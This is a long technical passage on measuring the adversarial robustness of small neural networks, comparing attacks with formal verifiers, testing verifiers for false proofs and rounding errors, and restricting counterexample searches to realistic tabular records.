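Severity shows how near the counterexamples inside the ball are, which can't be read from the frequency at one radius. It also limits how much lower the frequency could be at a smaller radius. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average distance among the vulnerable images is 2.82 steps, so at most 28% of them can be 10 or more steps away, or the average would be higher. The linear program would therefore have given a frequency of at least 44% at ε = 10.

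Severity can be misleading, however, as a score for comparing networks. Suppose two images have counterexamples at 6 and 18 steps, which gives a severity of 12 at ε = 20. Retraining moves these distances to 7 and 22. Both images are now safer, but only the first is still within ε, so the severity falls to 7, which looks worse. Something like this may have happened to LeNet, whose severity went from 12.4 to 11.7 while its frequency improved.

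The two numbers make more sense together. If one plots the frequency against the radius, an image with a counterexample at distance ρ contributes to the curve from ρ onwards. Up to ε, that is a strip of length ε − ρ. Adding up the strips and dividing by the number of images gives

area under the curve from 0 to ε = frequency × (ε − severity).

Here the frequency and severity are both measured at ε. Moving counterexamples further away can only shrink the area, so it avoids the problem with severity alone. For LeNet, the area fell by 23%, from 0.54 to 0.42, after retraining on the counterexamples found by the linear program. For the CIFAR-10 network, it fell by 9%, from 10.6 to 9.6, a larger improvement than one would infer from the frequency alone.

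The full curve, which Bastani and colleagues plotted for their networks, contains all of this information. It is useful because two networks can rank differently at different radii. As measured by the older search, the network retrained on the examples that search found is slightly better than the other retrained network near ε = 20 but worse at small radii, so the two curves cross.

### Curves from exact verifiers

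Exact verifiers can now produce such curves for small networks. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training. They paired each network with the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out pairs where the network misclassified the image. For each of the remaining 2,301 pairs, they searched a grid of radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, for the largest radius at which the verifier could prove that the label stays the same.

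Their search works like the halving search from the section on solvers, but it runs two queries at different radii in parallel and cancels one as soon as the other's result determines its answer. Each query had a one-hour time limit. On the training images, the search took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per image, compared with 1.5 seconds for the linear program on LeNet, but it found the distance to within one grid step for all but 2.6% of the combinations.

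Which network is more robust depends on the radius, so a comparison at one radius may not hold at another. At 0.012, a value common in earlier studies, one network was robust on all its training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If this holds more generally, a modest sample of images could be enough to estimate the whole distribution. But the test cannot confirm that the distances are log-normal, and with about 100 images it would miss moderate departures. For most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained adversarially on MNIST, the distances did not fit a log-normal distribution.

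They also found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, which is mildly reassuring for studies that pool the two, as Goyal and colleagues did in *DeepSaDe*. However, the mean distance was smaller on the test images for ten networks and the same for the other two. All 12 networks were evaluated on nearly the same images, so this pattern may only mean that the test images were a little harder.

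Some images are more vulnerable than others regardless of the network. The rank correlation between the distances in two networks averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, where 1 would mean that the images have the same order in both networks.

Since a curve is awkward for ranking networks, Kielhöfer and colleagues propose a measure called the robustness margin. They fix a tolerable share of vulnerable images, such as 5%, and report the radius at which the curve reaches it, rather than fixing a radius and reporting the share. They object to severity because it still requires someone to choose ε, and they argue that practitioners find it easier to choose an acceptable error rate.

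A confidence interval for the margin can be calculated from the ranked distances alone. With 100 images and a 5% share, the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest. In tests on three of the networks, at least 200 images were needed to reliably identify the more robust of two, or about 100 if one assumes a log-normal shape. The margin still depends on a single point of the curve. The two networks whose ranking reversed between 0.012 and 0.04 are rated equally robust at the 5% level.

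The curve can also shift a great deal between training runs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. All reached about 99.4% accuracy. The verifier α,β-CROWN then had five minutes for each of 100 test images at each radius:

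| Radius | Average share of images proved robust | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

By this count, increasing the radius by a third changes the set of networks from mostly robust to mostly vulnerable. An image also counts as a failure if the verifier runs out of time, so some of the drop may reflect harder queries rather than nearer counterexamples. The spread between networks is similar to that of the music networks in *DeepSaDe*, where the adversity index had a standard deviation of 0.28. With differences this large, an index from a single trained network is poor evidence about its training method.

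Unanswered queries become a serious problem on harder tasks. When Bosman and colleagues trained one of their small MNIST networks adversarially, about 60 to 70 times as many queries timed out as with ordinary training. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier answered no queries for 30% of the test images after ordinary training, and for 51% to 62% after adversarial training. Bosman and colleagues left that network out of the rest of their analysis. If a study counted such images as robust, a network's score could improve only because the network had become harder to verify.

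## Attack and proof compared on the same networks

On LeNet, three searches gave three different counts of vulnerable images, but none could show how many it had missed. A solver can determine this by checking the same networks with the same rule and radius. Flinkow and colleagues made such a comparison in May 2026. Their paper mainly presents a new way to train networks to obey logical rules, but its measurements also show how much weaker a failed attack is than a proof as evidence of robustness.

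### Three shares and one confusing name

The three measures come from *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021). Each concerns a rule that should hold throughout the ball around a data point.

- **Constraint accuracy** is the average share of randomly drawn inputs in the ball that obey the rule.
- **Constraint security** is the share of points at which a gradient attack finds no violation. The attack takes repeated small steps in the direction that makes a violation more likely, and stays inside the ball.
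- **Constraint satisfaction** is the share of points for which every input in the ball obeys the rule. Only a solver can establish this.

The first name is misleading because papers use it for different measures. Goyal and colleagues use it for the share of data points that satisfy the constraint, without any search. Casadio and colleagues note that an earlier paper used it for the attack measure. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the share of all predictions that satisfy the constraint. "Sampling share" is a clearer name for the random-sampling measure.

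Constraint satisfaction is the adversity index turned round, because every point that fails it counts towards the index. With the test points as anchor points,

AdI(δ) = 1 − constraint satisfaction.

The two definitions differ only in that the adversity index is limited to inputs in the permitted domain. Flinkow and colleagues define the ball without that limit, so a black pixel with value 0 could become negative. If their solver search allowed this, some of its counterexamples are not valid images.

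A proof rules out every attack, so on the same points constraint satisfaction can't exceed constraint security. The sampling share can be higher or lower than either, but it is usually far too optimistic. Suppose the score is linear within the ball and gives each of a small image's 784 pixels the same weight w. An attack that moves every pixel by δ in the harmful direction changes the score by 784wδ. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total has a standard deviation of only about 16wδ. The worst case is about 48 standard deviations away, too far for any practical number of random draws to come near it.

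For a rule that limits how far the output may move, Casadio and colleagues measured a sampling share of 100%. But Marabou could prove the same rule for at most 0.5% of the test images on networks with ordinary training.

### The networks and their rules

Flinkow and colleagues kept their networks small so that Marabou could handle them. Each has two convolutional layers, which apply the same few filters across the whole image, followed by two ordinary layers. The study includes three kinds of rule:

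- **Clothing and footwear.** Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. If the picture shows a T-shirt, pullover, dress, coat or shirt, the correct class must score higher than every kind of footwear, and the reverse holds for footwear. The network may confuse a shirt with a coat, but not with a sneaker. The radius is 0.1.
- **Dice.** The network marks which three faces of a die are visible in a photograph. It must mark exactly one face of each opposite pair. The radius is 4/255, or about 0.016.
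- **Robustness.** On MNIST digits, the correct class must have the highest score throughout a ball of radius 0.2. Unlike in Bastani and colleagues' measure, an image that the network misclassifies counts as a violation even at radius 0.

Flinkow and colleagues train networks under a rule by using a differentiable logic to translate the rule into a penalty. They compare several such logics, including DL2 (from 2019), Gödel logic (a "fuzzy" logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1) and their own Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). At each training step, an attack searches for a bad violation near each training image, and the penalty applies there. This method is stronger than the penalties in *SaDe* and *DeepSaDe*, which act only on the records themselves.

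Marabou checked every trained network on the same random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. All results are averages over networks trained with different random seeds. Nearly all the published percentages for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 100 images and five networks per method. The dice figures are consistent with the full test set of 68 photographs. Training took about three and a half days in total, and verification took almost nine.

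### What undecided points do to the index

An undecided point may or may not have a counterexample, so the index is a range:

1 − proved − undecided ≤ AdI ≤ 1 − proved.

For the DL2-trained networks on the clothing and footwear rule, the attack succeeds on 0.2% of the images. Marabou proves the rule for 31.0% and leaves 36.6% undecided, so the index lies between 32.4% and 69.0%. The lower bound is more than 150 times the attack's success rate.

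The MNIST networks trained with Gödel logic are a more extreme case. The attack finds violations for 5.3% of the images, and the networks misclassify about half of those without any attack. Marabou proves none of its images safe and leaves 0.4% undecided, so the index is at least 99.6%. Random sampling would also have been misleading, since 95.3% of the random inputs obey the rule.

The ranges narrow at smaller radii, where the queries are easier. At half the radius, the index of the DL2-trained clothing networks is between 5.6% and 14.4%.

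The clothing figures also include trousers and bags, which make up a fifth of Fashion-MNIST. The rule does not cover them because they belong to neither group, so they pass whatever the network does, as point C did in the four-point example. This probably explains why Marabou proved exactly 19.0% of the images safe for the networks trained without any rule, with a standard deviation of 0.0 between networks. If 19 of the 100 images show trousers or bags, those are the only ones that passed. Without them, the index rises to between 40% and 85% for the DL2-trained networks and is at least 98% for the networks trained without a rule.

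A rule can also be too weak to mean much. One of the study's robustness rules requires only that the correct class score above a fixed threshold, so a network that gives every class a high score obeys it. On Fashion-MNIST, Marabou proved that the QLL-trained networks obey this rule for 99.0% of the images, although they mislabel 13.3% of unaltered images.

### An attack with no slope to follow

The attacks reported above use the same logic as the training, which makes some of them very weak. Suppose a network gives a picture of a coat a score of 5 for "coat" and 2 for "sneaker". DL2 measures the violation as max(0, 2 − 5), which is 0 and stays at 0 when the pixels change slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. QLL uses 2 − 5 = −3, which still changes with the pixels. On the clothing rule, the DL2 attack and random sampling both found violations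 at a rate of 0.2%.

A zero gradient also weakens training, because training relies on the same kind of attack. On a simpler dice rule, which only forbids marking two opposite faces, the networks trained with Gödel logic have exactly the same average accuracy and proof results as those trained with no rule, so the rule apparently contributed almost nothing to their training.

Flinkow and colleagues knew that a weak attack could flatter a network, so in the appendix they also attack every network with the QLL version. The results change dramatically:

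| Rule | Training | Own attack succeeds | Common attack succeeds | Proved safe | Undecided | Adversity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing/footwear | DL2 | 0.2% | 38.2% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4–69.0% |
| Clothing/footwear | QLL | 1.0% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8–12.8% |
| Dice | DL2 | 10.0% | 65.9% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 90.3–96.8% |
| Dice | QLL | 48.5% | 50.3% | 14.7% | 5.9% | 79.4–85.3% |
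| MNIST robustness | Gödel | 5.3% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6–100% |
| MNIST robustness | DL2 | 29.6% | 76.9% | 10.4% | 26.4% | 63.2–89.6% |
| MNIST robustness | QLL | 32.3% | 32.2% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 24.0–54.0% |

For the Gödel-trained networks, the common attack finds nearly all the counterexamples, so the gap between 5.3% and 99.6% came from one badly chosen attack, not from a limit of attacks in general. For the DL2-trained clothing networks, the common attack's 38.2% falls inside the solver's range. The attack may have found nearly all the counterexamples there too, and the rest of the apparent gap may be due to Marabou's time limit.

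The results differ for the dice networks, where Marabou reports counterexamples for at least 90.3% of the images with DL2 training, and the common attack finds them for 65.9%. With QLL training the figures are 79.4% and 50.3%. Few queries are undecided, so slow proofs can't explain the difference. Either the attack misses a quarter or more of the vulnerable images, or the solver searched inputs that the attack did not, such as images with negative pixel values.

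Flinkow and colleagues conclude that the gap between attack and proof is consistently smaller with QLL training. That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of attack. Under the common attack, the gap on MNIST is 22 percentage points for QLL, 13 for DL2 and less than 1 for Gödel. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign, since the Gödel-trained networks have one because almost every image fails both tests.

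The case for QLL is stronger if it rests on the proofs alone. On MNIST, Marabou proves 46.0% of the images safe for QLL, against at most 10.4% for any other training method. QLL-trained networks were also trained against the common attack, so they may have overfitted to it.

### Why the headline figure is higher

Flinkow and colleagues report in their introduction that Marabou verified the clothing rule for 97.4% of the test images with QLL training, but their main table gives 87.2%. The figures come from networks trained with different settings of a parameter p, which controls how QLL treats "and".

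If a and b measure how badly two parts of a rule fail, QLL combines them as

(1/p) × log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

a smooth version of the larger of the two. The parameter determines how training divides its effort. With a = 0 and b = −1, the worse part receives 73% of the effort at p = 1 and more than 99% at p = 5. The shares of images proved safe were 97.4% at p = 1, 90.4% at p = 2, 87.2% at p = 5 and 88.0% at p = 10. The introduction uses the best of the four, whereas the main table uses p = 5 throughout.

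Picking the best setting after seeing the test results slightly favours QLL, since DL2 has no such setting. But all four QLL results are far above DL2's 31.0%, so the choice does not affect the ranking.

It is less clear that p = 1 gives safer networks. Marabou finds counterexamples for 0.6% of the images at p = 1 and 0.8% at p = 5. Almost all of the difference between 97.4% and 87.2% comes from undecided images, which make up 2.0% at p = 1 and 12.0% at p = 5. The networks trained with p = 1 may simply be easier to verify.

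### How much a hundred points can show

The "±" figures in the study are standard deviations between networks. They don't include the error from checking only some of the images. If a share s comes from n independently drawn points, its standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

For a rate of 31.0% measured on 100 images, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval for one network would run from about 22% to 40%, before allowing for undecided images. Averaging over five networks reduces the error less than averaging over five independent samples would, because all five networks are tested on the same 100 images. If the same images were difficult for all five, the average would be hardly more precise than the figure for one network.

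Even if a solver proves that there are no violations near any of 100 new points, this shows only that the index for further points is below 3%, with 95% confidence. The reasoning is the same as for the 1,000 random inputs, where finding no violations put the violation rate below 0.3%.

These calculations assume that the points had no influence on the model. Training points violate this assumption because training adjusted the weights to fit them. For example, a network could satisfy the rule around each of its 1,000 training points and violate it everywhere else. Its index would be 0 on the training points and 1 on new points, but treating the training points as new draws would put the index for new points below 0.003.

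A bound from new points doesn't carry over to the training points either. In the loan data, 30 records break the rule, and a flexible network could learn to reproduce those 30 decisions. It might then have more violations around its training records than around new ones, and a test sample with no violations would not rule this out. Measuring the index on the training points requires searching around them. If the solver reaches a definite answer for every training point, the result has no sampling error, but it describes only those points.

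Casadio and colleagues define their three shares on the training set but report results on the test set. Flinkow and colleagues use test points for both, which better predicts how a network will behave on new inputs.

### False counterexamples and false proofs

All of this assumes the solver's answers are right. Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is real, but there is no equally simple test for a proof. A false proof makes the index too low, and an attack will reveal the error only if it finds the counterexample the solver missed.

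In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) test for false proofs by hiding counterexamples in networks. They start with random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and choose a point near a corner of the ball around each. Then they train the network to give the wrong label at that point, by a small margin, and the right label everywhere else in the ball. They run strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discard any planted counterexample the attacks find. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 remained hidden.

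The hidden regions can be extremely small. In one of the networks with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, changing each input of a planted counterexample by about 0.00026 is enough to restore the correct label. A box of that half-width would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the ball.

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per query and counted how many of the 206 balls each one "proved" safe:

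| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on how it splits cases | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on how it splits cases | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The last two could not run the vision transformers, so they avoided 20 of the queries.

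α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use a software library that handled average pooling, a step that averages small patches of an image, incorrectly when the patches overlapped or left gaps. The developers have fixed it. The shared error is a warning about checking verifiers against each other, as the annual competition does, because two tools that use the same code can agree on a wrong answer. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimisation program.

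No verifier gave a false proof on the 16 networks with only ReLUs and standard layers, which contain 137 of the hidden counterexamples. This is somewhat reassuring for the adversity index, since the networks of Goyal and colleagues and of Flinkow and colleagues are of this kind. But the verifiers mostly ran out of time on these queries without giving an answer, so they had few chances to give a false proof.

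Troxell and colleagues test for the opposite error. They build networks that are robust by construction, so any reported counterexample must be false. In one design, the ReLUs come in pairs with inputs z and 2γ − z, where γ is positive. The two inputs add up to 2γ, so at least one is γ or more. The network takes the larger ReLU output from each pair, and the smallest of these is the correct class's score, which therefore never falls below γ. The other classes always score 0, so the network is robust at any radius.

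They gave five verifiers 225 queries from nine such designs, with 600 seconds for each:

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexamples | No answer or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 35 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 65 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 98 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 122 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight errors to numerical tolerance. Some queries use a radius of 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, or even closer, so a tiny error can change the answer. Such errors should have little effect on an adversity index because few data points in an ordinary dataset would lie so close to the limit.

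The correct answers are more certain for some of the 225 queries than for others. For the 22 that use polynomial networks, the evidence of robustness is that a numerical search from 50 starting points found no violations. This is much weaker evidence than the algebraic argument for the paired ReLUs.

Troxell and colleagues also tried radii slightly larger than the exact distance, where a counterexample must exist. This exposed a bug that produced false proofs in a widely used verifier, which they do not name. When a query had several alternatives joined by "or", one of the program's routines returned the answer for the last alternative instead of combining the answers for all of them. The music rule could trigger such a bug. If the network can label a Beatles song as classical but not as metal, and the program checks metal last, the program would report that no violation exists. The developers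 have fixed the bug. Sending each alternative as a separate query would also have avoided it.

### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs usually analyzes an ideal network that computes with exact numbers. Real computers round, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example. With double-precision numbers and rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If it subtracts first, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order may differ between machines and, on parallel hardware, even between runs.

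A proof that bounds the exact output therefore does not necessarily cover the network in use. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still be analysing the ideal network.

Such networks arise only when an attacker builds them deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are normally tiny and matter only when the output is very close to the rule's limit, but they can still cause real failures. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that violated a verified robustness claim, but they first had to adjust the brightness of the test image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations inside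 the certified radius of unaltered test images.

To allow for rounding errors, the solver could prove that a loan score is below −0.001 rather than just below 0. This margin would cover ordinary rounding errors smaller than 0.001, but not a network deliberately built to exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that compute with a limited set of whole-number values, which avoids rounding errors.

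### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs, and checking all their code would be nearly impossible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, a verifier can output its proof for a much smaller program to check.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of a proof, which is a tree. Each branching point is a case split, such as a ReLU being on or off. Each leaf has a list of weights, and multiplying that case's inequalities by these weights and adding them up must give a contradiction.

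The box centred on (0.40, 0.50) from the section on solvers is a small example. A counterexample in that box needs a positive output, and the solver split the search into two cases, one with h₁ on and one with h₁ off.

- With h₁ off, a counterexample needs h₂ > 0.3. But h₂ is at most 0.26, so adding the two inequalities gives 0.26 > 0.3.
- With h₁ on, h₂ must be on as well, and the proof records this as an intermediate step. A counterexample then needs x₁ + 3x₂ > 2.3. In this box, x₁ is at most 0.48 and x₂ at most 0.58. With weights 1 and 3, these limits add up to 2.22, so the case would require 2.22 > 2.3.

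The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the arithmetic is right. It does not have to find the splits or the weights.

The main difficulty with proofs is their size. A proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of ReLUs, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Few verifiers produce proofs, and most of those that do use their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes the proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read. In the paper's tests, the proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases.

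A study could publish a counterexample for every point counted in an adversity index and a checkable proof for every point left out. Readers could then confirm the index without trusting the solver. The proofs would still assume exact arithmetic, so rounding differences in the deployed network would need a separate check.

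## Limiting the search to realistic records in tabular data

A counterexample can pass every arithmetic check and still describe an impossible record, such as a household with half a bedroom. Goyal and colleagues searched near the data to avoid such inputs, but even a small box around a real record contains many records that could never exist. One remedy is to give the solver rules about which records can exist, so that it returns only counterexamples that obey them.

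### From the whole domain to the data alone

For each data point d, the search set is the set of inputs that the solver may return. The index is then the share of data points whose search set contains a counterexample. Four search sets form a chain, each contained in the one above it:

| Search set for d | Resulting index |
|---|---|
| The whole domain | 0 if the model obeys the constraint everywhere, otherwise 1 |
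| All inputs in the domain within δ of d | The adversity index |
| Those of them that obey the record rules | The adversity index for realistic records |
| d alone | One minus constraint accuracy |

Removing inputs from the search set cannot add counterexamples, so the index can only fall or stay the same from one row to the next. The last row gives the adversity index at δ = 0.

This reasoning assumes that the record rules accept every data point. Learned rules often reject some, and the index can then fall below one minus constraint accuracy. Keeping each data point d in its own search set, even if the rules reject it, prevents this.

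A search set can produce false alarms, which are counterexamples that could never occur, and misses, which are counterexamples that could occur but lie outside the set. Searching the whole domain causes only false alarms, while checking just the data causes only misses. Searching the ball causes both, because it includes records with half a bedroom and leaves out customers unlike anyone in the data. Record rules can remove false alarms from the ball but can't recover its misses.

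### Values that a database can hold

The simplest record rules state which values a feature can take. Suppose both features in the four-point example come from a database that stores them in steps of 0.05. The constraint is still f ≤ 0 whenever x₁ ≤ 0.5.

At δ = 0.02, the continuous ball around A = (0.45, 0.60) contains the counterexample (0.47, 0.62), where f is 0.03, but the database cannot store that input. The only input in the ball that the database can store is A itself, where f is −0.05, so A no longer counts toward the index, which falls from 0.5 to 0.25. D still counts because its own prediction breaks the constraint.

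The steps push some of the nearest counterexamples further away:

| Point | Distance to a counterexample, any values | Distance to a recordable counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A | just over 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| B | just over 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

At δ = 0.1, the index is 0.5 whether or not the search is restricted to steps. The restriction has the most effect when the radius is smaller than one step. In the household survey, for example, a search limited to whole bedrooms could not change the bedroom count at such a radius.

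Excluding values that the database cannot store removes only false alarms, but guessing a rule from the data can also remove real counterexamples. In the example, only A and C have an x₁ of 0.4 or more, and both happen to have an x₂ of 0.60. If a program treated this coincidence as a rule, then at δ = 0.05 it would exclude every recordable counterexample around A, including (0.45, 0.65), where f is 0.10. The index would again fall from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the excluded records could occur in practice.

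### Learning rules from the records

Experts can write record rules by hand, but this takes time, and they may overlook some. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learn the rules from data instead. (Their "domain constraints" are record rules, not requirements on a model's output.) They use an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984:

1. The program lists every possible rule of a certain form. Each rule names some values for every feature, and a record satisfies the rule if at least one of its features has a named value.
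2. The program goes through the data and deletes every rule that some record fails.
3. The remaining rules hold for all the data, and the program assumes that they hold for every other record too.

Suppose a network connection uses one of two protocols, TCP or UDP, and one of three services, SSH, DNS or NTP. The data contain SSH and DNS over TCP, and DNS and NTP over UDP. One surviving rule is "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", which excludes SSH over UDP. Another excludes NTP over TCP. For continuous features, the program first groups the values into ranges.

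Sheatsley and colleagues call a set of rules sound if every record it accepts can exist, and complete if it accepts every record that can exist. A search limited by sound rules reports no violations on impossible records, and complete rules never cause it to miss a violation on a possible record.

The strictness of the rules depends on k, the largest number of values a rule may name for each feature. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two features, one with the values A to D and the other with the values 1 to 4. The data contain four of the 16 possible records: A4, B4, C4 and D1.

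- With k = 1, one rule survives: the first feature is D or the second is 4. It accepts seven records.
- With k = 2, the surviving rules accept five records, the four in the data and D4.
- With k = 3, they accept only the four in the data.

In the last case, the rules accept only the observed records. A rule that lists three of the four values for each feature excludes exactly one record. The program deletes the four rules that exclude observed records, and the other twelve exclude all the unobserved ones. These rules are sound, since every record they accept is known to exist, but they reject any new customer whose record does not exactly match an existing one. A search under these rules would need no solver, because it would only have to check the model's predictions for the other data points in the ball.

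Sheatsley and colleagues chose k = 1 for their experiments to give an attacker as much freedom as possible. They used two datasets, one of roughly 100,000 network connections, some of them attacks, and one of 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages that imitate real sites to steal passwords. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so they kept only 11 of 41 features for the connections and 10 of 48 for the pages. The algorithm found 5,330 rules for the connections and 1,995 for the pages.

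Rules learned from the training records alone rejected 1.7% of the test connections and 0.45% of the test pages, so they exclude few real records. These rates do not measure how many impossible records the rules let through.

An ordinary gradient attack does not enforce such rules, and up to 82% of the inputs it produced broke them. Sheatsley and colleagues then had a solver repair each of these inputs by changing up to a fifth of its features, and they did not count an input that still broke the rules as a successful attack. In the best case, these restrictions raised the network's accuracy under attack by 34%. They concluded that data with such rules are inherently more robust.

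That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The solver received the record rules but not the network, so a repair could easily turn a counterexample back into a correctly classified record. A realistic counterexample may still exist when a repair fails in this way. A later search under the same kind of rules was much more successful.

### Rules that allow exceptions

Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule as soon as one record breaks it, so a single typing error can remove a correct rule. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from database research that keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data break it. These rules are denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that cannot all hold at once.

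A denial constraint usually compares two records. In an invented example for the household survey, no household has both a lower income and a larger floor area than a reference household. If the reference household has an income of 50,000 pesos and a floor area of 300, the rule becomes "income is at least 50,000, or floor area is at most 300", which a solver can use directly. Comparing every new record with every training record would produce far too many rules, so Ben-Tov and colleagues rank the constraints and keep the best 5,000, each with one reference record.

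They measured the quality of the learned rules on data from a bank's marketing campaign. Completeness is the share of test records that satisfy all the learned rules. They measured soundness using four "golden" rules that Deutch and a coauthor had worked out for an earlier study. One is that a client whom the bank has never contacted cannot have a result from an earlier campaign. The program takes a test record that satisfies the learned rules, changes it to break a golden rule, and checks whether it now breaks any learned rule.

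| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, k = 1 | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's rules, which seemed good on held-out records, miss more than 90% of the planted errors. The chosen set catches three quarters of them but also rejects 11.7% of the real clients.

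The soundness figures depend on the golden rules, some of which exclude records that are possible. One rule requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old. A married student is unusual but possible, and 0.2% of the records break this rule. The measured soundness therefore comes partly from rejecting unusual people, and those rejections would count as misses in an adversity index.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then searched for misclassified records near real ones. Numerical features could change by up to a thirtieth of their range (δ ≈ 0.033), and categories could change freely. Besides the bank data, they used phishing pages and the "adult" dataset, in which a network predicts whether a person has a high income. They tested a standard ReLU network and TabNet, a network designed for tabular data. The version of their search that tries to change few features gave these results:

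| Data | Network | Misclassified record found, rules ignored | Found and happens to obey the rules | Found and obeys the rules after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Standard | 78.1% | 16.0% | 27.3% |
| Bank | TabNet | 52.5% | 9.2% | 17.6% |
| Phishing | Standard | 94.0% | 47.4% | 58.5% |
| Phishing | TabNet | 83.7% | 30.0% | 44.1% |
| Adult | Standard | 87.5% | 20.4% | 32.4% |
| Adult | TabNet | 82.0% | 22.0% | 43.7% |

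The "rules ignored" column gives a lower bound on the index for the wider search set, and the last column gives one for the realistic records. The middle column gives the result of searching without the rules and then discarding impossible records. For the standard network on the bank data, this finds a realistic counterexample for 16.0% of the clients, but repairing the results raises the figure to 27.3%. Filtering misses many realistic counterexamples because the search stops at the first misclassified record, and a realistic one may lie elsewhere in the same ball.

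In the same test, the repairs reduced the share of misclassified records from 78.1% to 44.7%. The figure after repair is probably too low, because this solver also works without the network.

The result also depends heavily on the rule set. The search succeeded for about 78% of the clients with bank rules about as loose as the 100-rule set, but for about 30% with rules about as strict as the chosen set. Most of this drop probably comes from fewer false alarms, since the stricter rules catch far more planted errors. But they also reject more real clients, and counterexamples may be unusual records that such rules are especially likely to reject. An index for realistic records is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the completeness and soundness of its rules.

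Ben-Tov and colleagues also repeated the phishing test with Valiant's rules. Their search found misclassified pages that obeyed the rules in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% in the earlier study. The two studies used different networks and grouped continuous values differently, so the searches alone don't explain the gap. But when Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt the earlier gradient attack and ran it on their own network, it succeeded in only 32.4% of cases. Much of the robustness that Sheatsley and colleagues attributed to the rules seems to have come from a weak search.

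A record can obey the learned rules and still be unrealistic. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to build working pages with the features that each search returned. At best, they succeeded for about 55% of the pages. Adding the learned rules did not improve on a search that changed as few features as possible, because the rules did not cover subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of link. Changing only one or two features leaves most of the relations in a real record intact, including those that nobody has written down.

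### Adding the rules to the query

A solver that receives the network and the record rules together avoids the problem with repairs. The query for an anchor point then also requires the input to obey the record rules. Most of these rules are easy to write as part of the formula. A feature in steps of 0.05 becomes 0.05 × n, where n is a whole number. A yes-or-no feature must be 0 or 1, and if several such features encode one categorical variable, they must add up to 1. A rule from Valiant's algorithm is an "or" of permitted values, and a denial constraint with a fixed reference record is an "or" of inequalities. SMT solvers and mixed-integer programs can handle all of these. A verifier that accepts only continuous inputs and simple inequalities would have to split the query into cases.

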